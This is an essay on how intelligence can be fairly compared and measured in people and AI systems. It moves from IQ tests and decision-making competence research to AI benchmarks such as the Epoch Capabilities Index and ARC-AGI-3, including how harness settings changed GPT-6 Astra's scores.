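The natural reply to Hanson and Patel is to compare people and machines from equal starting positions. Chess does this by giving both players the same pieces. Duplicate bridge goes further by having different tables play the same deals, so a pair's result depends much less on the luck of the cards.

The same method also works for systems that have intelligence but no power. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a brilliant AI on a computer with no way to affect the world. It achieves nothing, so it seems to have no optimisation power. We can compare it fairly with other systems by giving each the same screen on which to print answers.

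Comparing how well two systems decide in the same context is easy for software, because engineers can run two programs on identical computers with the same data and time limit. It is much harder for rulers, because nobody can put a hundred people in charge of the same country in the same year. Historians have to estimate what someone else would have done, usually from a few cases that differ in many other ways. Comparing engineers with natural selection in this way would require giving the engineers billions of years, as Yudkowsky imagines.

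We also have to decide what is part of the starting position. It seems fair to equalise money and passwords. Education is less clear, since what people know affects nearly every decision they make. One reader said he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as its engineers. If we equalise everything that helps people decide, including their brains, no differences will be left to measure.

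The result also depends on when the comparison starts. Comparing rulers from the day they take office leaves out whatever skill got them there. Stalin was a shoemaker's son, so a comparison that began in his youth would include his rise to power, but it might also count luck as skill. If a million people enter a lottery with one prize, the winner's result scores 19.9 bits, although buying a ticket scores only about 0.00002 bits on average. Telling a skilled rise from a lucky one would require many similar careers, and few people have had careers like Stalin's.

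Even a fair comparison may not produce a single ranking, because some people and systems make better use of extra resources than others. One manager might run a small shop better than another but run a chain of 500 shops worse. Their ranking would then depend on the job, so an employer would have to specify which one before comparing them.

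## People: test scores, rules of thumb and good decisions

Comparing rulers fairly is nearly impossible, but psychologists can ask thousands of people the same questions. If intelligence is how well someone decides, and intelligence tests measure it, people with high scores should make better decisions than people with low scores. On average they do, but the link is weaker than we would expect if the tests measured how well people decide.

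### What an IQ test measures

Binet's first test had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Wechsler thought the early tests depended too much on language, which put deaf people at a disadvantage, so he added problems without words. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test meant to be fairer across cultures, people choose the shape that best continues the pattern in a sequence.

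A child's IQ was originally a "mental age" divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Test designers now fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 has therefore done better than about 84% of the comparison group, and someone with an IQ of 130 better than about 98%. Like Elo ratings, the scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

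Legg and Hutter report that IQ scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well. Psychologists mostly agree that the tests measure something important, but they don't agree that it is the whole of intelligence.

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation puts a number on this, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. He called the common factor behind these positive correlations *g*, for general intelligence. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.8 with g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a shape puzzle 0.6, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with g:

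- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and shapes: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and shapes: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Psychologists can observe only the three results, so they work backwards from them. They multiply the two that involve vocabulary and divide by the third, which gives 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is vocabulary's correlation with g. With more tests, the calculation is longer but the idea is the same.

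Because g summarises how people differ, it gives no information about a single system on its own. If everybody got identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g, however good their decisions were. Abilities that go together in people also need not go together in a machine. Remembering digits is trivial for a computer, which is one reason to be careful with AI models' scores on tests designed for people.

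Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into *fluid* intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult, but usually has less crystallised intelligence.

### Decisions on paper and in life

A question on an IQ test is unlike most decisions, because somebody else has chosen the goal and made sure there is a right answer. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, tested decisions more directly. They gave adults seven sets of tasks, one of which they later dropped because it was unreliable. These six remain:

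| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Following a stated rule for choosing a product |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money that nobody can get back |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same answer when the wording changes from gains to losses |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together |
| Recognising social norms | Knowing what one's peers find acceptable |
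| Under- and overconfidence | Knowing how much one knows |

In one sunk-cost question, a buyer has paid $100 towards a $200 gold ring and still owes $100. A shop across the street then offers the same ring for $90. The first $100 is gone either way, so it is better to spend $90 at the new shop than $100 at the old one.

The tasks mostly test whether people follow principles that an expected-utility maximiser would follow, not how much utility they get. Someone who thinks they have a 90% chance of a car accident next year and a 10% chance of avoiding one is consistent, but almost certainly wrong. So the researchers also asked about 41 bad outcomes over the previous ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. They counted an outcome only if it could have happened to that person, so a missed flight counted only for people who had booked one.

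The 360 participants came from the Pittsburgh area and were between 18 and 88 years old. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a summary of the test, reports that overall decision-making competence correlated 0.61 with Raven's puzzles, 0.50 with a reading test and 0.29 with avoiding bad outcomes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which was about 37% for competence and the puzzles but only 8% for competence and avoiding bad outcomes.

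*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) looked at the outcomes one by one. People in the lower half on competence had experienced 32.3% of the negative outcomes they could have had, compared with 24.8% for the upper half. Of those who had rented a home, 24% of the lower half had been thrown out of one, compared with 3% of the upper half. But the upper half were more likely to have got lost while driving and to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt.

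Poverty explains part of the overall difference. Poorer participants tended to score lower on competence, and Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff note that these participants may also face harder choices and have less money to limit the damage. When the researchers controlled for age and social status, the standardised effect of competence on bad outcomes fell from −0.26 to −0.15. The true effect may be smaller still, because they judged status only by which community organisation had recruited each person. A fair comparison would need people with the same options, as with the heir and the nurse.

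*Decision-Making Competence*, a later review by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), reports that the link remained after controlling for Raven's puzzles, the reading test, social status and demographics together. Among people with similar test scores and backgrounds, the better decision-makers still reported fewer bad outcomes. That is decent evidence that the tasks measure something IQ tests miss. But participants reported the outcomes themselves. The two short tests also measure ability imperfectly, so some of the remaining link could reflect ability they missed.

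The review suggests that motivation, control of emotions and experience make up some of the difference. Older adults did worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs, perhaps because they have learned to worry less about losses. On the utility view, neither age group decides better in general.

### Has anyone found the same thing since?

Researchers have repeated the tests with groups including students in Italy, China and Slovakia and adults in Britain and Sweden, and people who did well on one task again tended to do well on the rest. The longest follow-up, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), used an American study that had recruited children partly by whether their fathers had a history of drug or alcohol problems. Among 146 people who took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version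 at 30, the two scores correlated 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability.

Much of this stability came from one task, applying decision rules, where scores correlated 0.55 across the eleven years. Scores for sunk costs correlated only 0.18, and scores for overconfidence did not correlate. Within the adult test, the average correlation between tasks was just 0.15. People do seem to have a general ability to decide well, but whether somebody ignores sunk costs is a poor guide to whether they are overconfident.

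People with higher scores also reported less delinquency, cannabis use and early sex. After controlling for ability, many of these links held for the youth test, but most of those for the adult test were no longer statistically significant. The replications therefore give stronger support to the claim that the tasks belong together than to the claim that they predict life outcomes better than IQ tests do.

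### Clever people and common mistakes

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have argued for a sharper separation between intelligence and good decisions. They reported seven studies in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These biases included framing effects, the sunk-cost effect and the conjunction effect, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found much the same for "myside bias", the tendency to find more arguments for one's own opinion than against it.

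How closely these biases are linked to intelligence depends partly on the design of the experiment. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich's group, describes many of them as "quite independent of intelligence" in between-subjects designs, in which each person sees only one version of a question. Half the participants might read that a plan will save 600 of 1,200 animals, and the other half that 600 will die, so even a very able reader gets no hint that the wording matters. In the decision-making competence test, everybody answers both versions, and an able person can notice that they are equivalent. Stanovich's group also mostly tested university students, whose abilities vary less than the general public's, and this tends to lower correlations.

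Ability does help people avoid some biases. Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores were less prone to "probability matching", which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, the best policy is to always guess red, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who guesses red 70% of the time and green 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

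Stanovich's explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when they try, while rationality also depends on whether they try. In a popular example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can check this, so a wrong answer suggests that the person didn't check. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that a short test of such problems predicted people's biases even after controlling for intelligence and other measures.

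Intelligence and rationality are still clearly related. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people several tests of each. They then correlated what the intelligence tests had in common with what the rationality tests had in common, which removes much of the random error in single tests. The correlation was 0.54, so the two shared about 29% of their variation. Some of the rationality tests had little in common with the others, though, so what they shared is a slightly shaky measure of rationality.

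Part of this dispute is about words. Stanovich would call a man who scores 140 on an IQ test and keeps investing in a doomed restaurant intelligent but irrational. On the utility view, he is intelligent at test puzzles and unintelligent about restaurants. Stanovich's "rationality" is close to "intelligence" on the utility view. If the utility view's use of the word is right, an IQ test is a useful but limited test of intelligence.

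### Take the best

Most of these tests count any departure from the principles of rational choice as a mistake, which can be too strict. Parker and colleagues mention that people rate a team more highly when told it succeeds 60% of the time than when told it fails 40% of the time. Although this looks like a framing error, the wording is a clue to the team's quality, because speakers usually quote success rates for teams they consider successful.

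The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has gone further and argued that rules of thumb which ignore most of the available information can lead to better decisions than methods that use all of it. His best-known example, which he developed with Daniel Goldstein, is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more people, one follows three steps:

1. Look at the most reliable clue first. A clue's reliability, or *validity*, is how often it points to the larger city when it points to either.
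2. If the clue doesn't distinguish the cities, go to the next most reliable one.
3. As soon as a clue does distinguish them, choose the city it favours and ignore everything else. If none does, guess.

Here are two invented cities, with the clues in order of validity. The last two columns show how many thousands of people each feature adds to a city's expected population in two imaginary countries.

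| Clue | Northport | Southfield | Weight in first country | Weight in second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | No | No | 800 | 250 |
| Top football team | Yes | No | 400 | 200 |
| Main-line station | No | Yes | 200 | 150 |
| University | No | Yes | 100 | 120 |

Neither city is the capital, so take-the-best moves on to the football clue, chooses Northport and stops. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a weight for every clue and adds them up. In the first country, the totals favour Northport by 400 to 300, so both methods agree. In the second, they favour Southfield by 270 to 200, so take-the-best is wrong to choose Northport if the weights are a good guide.

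Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared such methods in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), using 20 sets of real data and questions like which of two cities is larger or which of two schools has more dropouts. They fitted each method to half of the data, then tested it on each half.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
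| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

On new data, take-the-best scored 0.42 and regression scored 0.36, normalised with guessing as the baseline. The lead is small, but take-the-best used less than a third of the clues.

### Why ignoring information can help

Regression did worse because it fitted the first half of the data too closely. Some patterns in a small sample are due to chance, and a method with many adjustable weights will fit those along with the real ones.

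Suppose having a university really adds 20,000 people to a city, but an estimate from a small sample is typically wrong by 30,000. Statisticians often measure error by its square. Counting in thousands, ignoring universities gives a squared error of 20² = 400, while using the estimate gives 30² = 900, so ignoring them is better even though they matter. With four times as many cities, the typical error halves to 15,000 and its square is 225, so it's better to use the estimate.

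This shows that take-the-best loses when there is plenty of data. It also loses when the clues have similar weights, as in the second country, because several weaker clues can together outweigh a stronger one. In the first country, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so this can't happen, and adding up the weights can't beat take-the-best. Take-the-best will also do badly if the clues are in the wrong order.

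Ordinary regression was also a rather weak benchmark. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and regression lie at opposite ends of a range of methods. The methods in between reduce the influence of uncertain information without discarding it, and they did best in all the simulations. This is strong evidence against the idea that ignorance is an advantage in itself. A person without a computer may still be better off with the simple rule, because it takes seconds.

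Gigerenzer calls a rule *ecologically rational* when it suits the structure of its environment. This is close to the claim that intelligence depends on context. A fixed rule can go from excellent to terrible when the context changes, as "always guess one head" did.

### Who deserves the credit?

If take-the-best makes good decisions in one country and bad ones in another, perhaps the intelligence belongs to whoever knows when to use the rule. In an invented example, take-the-best is right 80% of the time in the first country and 60% in the second, while adding up the clues is right 70% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Someone who makes equally many decisions in each country would be right 70% of the time by always using take-the-best, 75% by always adding, and 80% by using the better method in each country.

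So choosing well scores five percentage points higher than the better fixed rule. But choosing by coin toss averages 72.5%, which is worse than always adding. In this example, a person has to pick the right method more than two-thirds of the time to do better than by always adding.

The test of decision-making competence can't measure how well people choose which rule to use. In the task on applying decision rules, the question states the rule, for example that Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating, and participants only have to apply it. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out the judicious use of rules of thumb, which may be a large part of deciding well outside the laboratory.

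The utility view can credit both the rule and the person, depending on what we compare. We judge a rule by comparing it with other rules in the same environment, and a person by comparing their results with those of people who know the same rules. Comparing people requires a range of environments, because if one rule always works best, a person who chose it carefully will do no better than someone who knows no other. The comparison also can't completely separate judgement from instruction, because "Use take-the-best when you have little data" is itself a rule that somebody may have learned from a textbook.

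### The child who doesn't care

A girl who could solve every puzzle in Raven's test might tick answers at random so that she can go outside sooner. Her score would be no better than chance, but hardly anyone would conclude that she lacks intelligence, because the score doesn't show what she could have done.

Many definitions of intelligence are about what someone can do. Fifty-two experts signed a statement calling it "a very general mental capability", and the psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Robert Sternberg comes closer to achievement by defining "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. Legg and Hutter's definition mixes the two. They write of an *ability* to achieve goals, but their formula adds up the rewards an agent can expect from its actual behavior, so an agent that could earn every reward but doesn't act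 to earn them gets a low score.

They accept that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That may be true of an agent that would never act under any circumstances. But the girl's ability is easy to observe if someone offers her a reward she wants, and it matters to a teacher deciding which class she should join. Researchers already test animals this way, using food as the reward. The method isn't perfect, since an animal may fail because it can't solve the problem or because it never understood what the problem was.

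One answer from the utility view is that the girl decided well by her own standard, if she wanted to get outside. This is fair, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to get the bat-and-ball problem right, could easily do so, and still says 10 cents. He has decided badly by his own standard. Burgoyne and colleagues quote the psychologist Jonathan Evans on this difference between "what people are able to do and what they are inclined to do".

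The other answer is to treat ability as performance in a different context. Saying the girl could solve the puzzles means she would solve them if she cared, so we can offer her a prize and score her again. This works well for most purposes, but someone has to decide how big the prize should be and how long to let her try. A nervous child might do worse with a prize at stake, so no single set of conditions will bring out the best in everyone.

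There is also a good reason to keep a separate measure of ability. If intelligence *means* deciding well, then intelligent people decide better by definition, and no survey is needed to show it. The correlation of 0.29 between competence on paper and avoiding bad outcomes, found in a survey of 360 people in Pittsburgh, is informative only because the researchers measured the two separately. Someone who holds the utility view can still ask whether good performance on one set of decisions predicts good performance on another, and with people it usually does so somewhat.

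## AI models that excel at some tasks and fail at easier ones

People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so a single score gives a rough idea of what a person can do. AI models are harder to sum up with one score. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes language models that can solve research-level mathematics problems but have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Models can also use hundreds of languages, yet make mistakes when someone reverses the order of the words. Researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence".

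Nguyen thinks this helps explain why experts disagree so much about AI. Researchers who studied the range of things the language model GPT-4 could do thought it could reasonably count as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people at most tasks. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts more weight on planning and understanding the world, said current systems weren't as smart as a house cat. If intelligence is a single scale, at least one of these judgements is badly wrong. Otherwise, both may be fair descriptions of different abilities.

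### Too many dimensions for one number

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Their argument against a single scale goes like this:

1. Even the simplest thing that uses information to achieve goals can succeed in some environments.
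2. Nothing finite could achieve every goal in every environment.
3. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree.
4. A system can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another, so these degrees have an enormous number of dimensions.
5. There is no non-arbitrary way to sort all the goals and environments into kinds and decide how much each kind should count.
6. So no single number for general intelligence is non-arbitrary.

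The first three steps fit the utility view well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the last two by imagining someone who lists every type of task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Someone else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number.

They also think people seem more general than they are, because we judge generality by the tasks and places that suit us. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

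Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and expect strange intelligence to make mistakes that few people would. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. Such a mistake is therefore weak evidence about the system's other abilities.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but a machine can be good at such puzzles without having the other abilities that people who are good at them tend to have.

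The argument is a convincing objection to scoring intelligence with a single number, since nobody has a neutral way to weight the tasks, but it is less convincing as an objection to ranking models, because different weights often produce the same order.

### When the weights make no difference

Here are invented scores for three models on three kinds of task.

| Model | Coding | Arithmetic | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on vision |
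|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Model A beats B on every task, so it ranks higher whatever positive weights we give the tasks. The order of A and C depends on the weights, because each beats the other on at least one task. A ranking that holds for all positive weights is therefore a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs, such as A and C, unranked.

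Even A and C can be compared. If coding and arithmetic count equally, A scores higher overall as long as vision gets less than 40% of the total weight. So people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree that A is better, provided they all keep vision below 40%.

The more tasks two systems are compared on, the less likely it is that one of them is better at all of them. If two models are evenly matched and each task is like a coin toss between them, the chance that one model wins every task is one in four for three tasks, but only one in 512 for ten. A single unusual task can also prevent one system from being better at everything. For example, a person beats a thermostat at nearly every task, but not at responding to the temperature every minute for a year.

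Real rankings show the same thing. On the website Arena, users vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models, and the votes produce Elo ratings. In the results for the week of 12 October, reported in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first for code and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came ninth. For building the visible part of websites, Astra came second and Argon was not in the top three. The differences are small, though. Argon's 20-point lead for code predicts that users will prefer its answer to Astra's only 53% of the time, and the lead is within the margin of error.

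### The case for one number

A partial order that doesn't rank the best candidates against each other is little help to someone who must choose one model for many different jobs. This is one reason single-number rankings are popular. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on one such ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

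There is a better argument for a single number if different abilities tend to rise together. The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets two numbers, one for its difficulty and one, the slope, for how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones:

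predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1 and invented numbers for the rest, the predictions look like this:

| | Benchmark with difficulty 1 | Benchmark with difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Model with capability 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In practice, researchers start with the models' scores and find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on the same scale, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks. Like Elo ratings, the scale has no natural zero.

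The method partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because nobody has to choose the weights by hand, though somebody still has to choose the benchmarks. It also gives a shallow slope to a benchmark whose results don't follow the general pattern, so an unusual ability has little effect on the index even if it is valuable.

How much a single number leaves out depends on how much of the variation between models one factor explains, as with the g factor in people. Even if that factor explains most of the variation, a model that ranks higher on it can do worse on many tasks. Suppose it explained 80% of the variation on every task (an invented figure), with the rest varying independently from task to task. If scores followed a bell curve, a model half a standard deviation ahead of another on that factor would still score lower on about a quarter of tasks. It would score higher on all of ten tasks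 only about 6% of the time.

A strong factor also doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations. For example, suppose a company's models have ten unrelated skills. If the company doubles its budget and spends the extra on all ten, the scores will rise together and look like the product of one ability.

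A factor found among language models may not extend to other systems, because companies train these models in similar ways on much of the same text and try to improve them on many of the same benchmarks. For example, if we estimated a chess computer's capability from its chess results, we would predict that it writes excellent essays, when it can't write essays at all.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the factor, just as shorthand for how well someone or something does on a group of tests. That seems the right way to read the Epoch index too. It is a useful summary for models like those used to build it.

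Another option is to publish a profile of each model instead of ranking them, as *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends. The profiles might show that one model is more accurate than another but worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right. A ranking would lose that information, though a buyer still has to decide which parts of a profile matter for the job.

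### Scoring a game against people

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It develops his idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new things. Each of its 135 environments is an unfamiliar game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions.

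*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, bases the score on how many actions a system needs to finish each level, compared with a person seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which tests another way of connecting models to the games, gives the official formula with the cap applied after squaring.

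Later levels are harder and count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Unfinished levels score zero, and no game can score more than 100%.

The squaring can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes the first three of five levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person on each, so it scores 25%. Without the squaring, the second system would score 50% and rank first. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise blind trial and error more heavily. This is reasonable for a test of learning efficiency, but someone who mainly needed the games finished would prefer the second system.

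The scale is similar to the normalised score. Random play scores close to zero because it hardly ever finishes a level after the first. A score of 100% represents good human performance, not the best possible, so two systems that both play much more efficiently than people can get the same score. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions.

The human baseline is also a choice. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, it was the upper-median player among those who finished the level, such as the third-best of five.

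The foundation's claim that people can solve all the environments means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A model could therefore score higher than most people and still be far below 100%.

### One model with two scores

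When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, relays its moves and controls what it can remember between turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between turns and summarised long games instead of dropping the oldest parts, a process called "compaction". ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

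| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from this comparison that the software around the model mattered more than the reasoning setting.

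OpenAI had found the same problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its plans, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

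Some comparisons in the news mixed these conditions. Many people, including TNW in its early coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a large improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2% either, because Sol got that score on the public games, which are easier.

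### Does the score belong to the model?

Astra's two scores show that changing the harness while keeping the model makes a big difference. Changing the model matters a lot too, since Sol had similar help with its memory and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The model and harness work together, so there is no natural way to say what share of the 99.9% is due to each.

It is more useful to ask what the harness adds. Researchers at Duke University built one with strategies for particular games, and it raised the score of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% belonged to the researchers, just as the intelligence behind Block's lookup table belonged to its programmers. The adapter that helped Astra let the model keep what it had worked out for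 itself, and contained no strategies for particular games.

Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledges that different settings could make comparisons between companies less fair, but accepts this if the companies report the settings and the cost.

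On the utility view, both of Astra's scores are right, because they belong to different systems. Barack and Jaegle made the same point about the man who found his way to the museum better with his notebook than without it. Someone who plans to use Astra with its memory features should look at the 99.9%. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, though these are rather strange, since few people would play well if they forgot their reasoning after each move and could rely only on their own notes.

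Tools further complicate the comparison with people. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad.

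The comparison with people also depends on which resources are counted. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not thinking. By that measure Astra has overtaken people: with the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. If the score included cost, people would still be far ahead.

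*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates results by resources for this reason. One group of systems ran offline for nine hours on a single graphics processor, and the other consisted of leading models with no such limits. The paper also argues that success in the games depends on perception rather than planning. The test's designers had reached the opposite conclusion about perception, because a model that scored 0% could do very well at the same game once given the right strategy. If the newer paper is right, low scores partly reflect how hard it is for a model to see a picture in a grid of numbers.

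It is also unclear how far success in these games carries over to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar puzzles, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

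This is modest evidence about one model, and it doesn't show that Astra has the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and says it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that Astra meets the test's standard but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Choosing what counts

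Choosing the tasks for a test means deciding what is worth doing well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because calling something intelligent both describes it and evaluates it. They show how different values lead to different definitions of AGI:

- OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work".
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
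- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept letting values shape a definition, but they object that people often present these choices as purely technical, which hides the question of who should make them.

The utility view can accept all of this, since it already requires somebody to choose the standard. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, for example, list data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save, but they use the number of actions to represent them all, which they call an "opinionated decision".

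Some researchers would say that the choice of tasks matters less than this suggests, because good tests all measure the same thing. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard call this position realism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that all systems have in varying degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to its own context, with no common standard for comparing them. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on a particular set of benchmarks. Realists tend to attribute a model's strange failures to unfinished engineering, while pluralists tend to attribute them to a difference in kind.

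Desert ants illustrate the disagreement between realists and pluralists. They find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. Realists say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in an outside observer's description.

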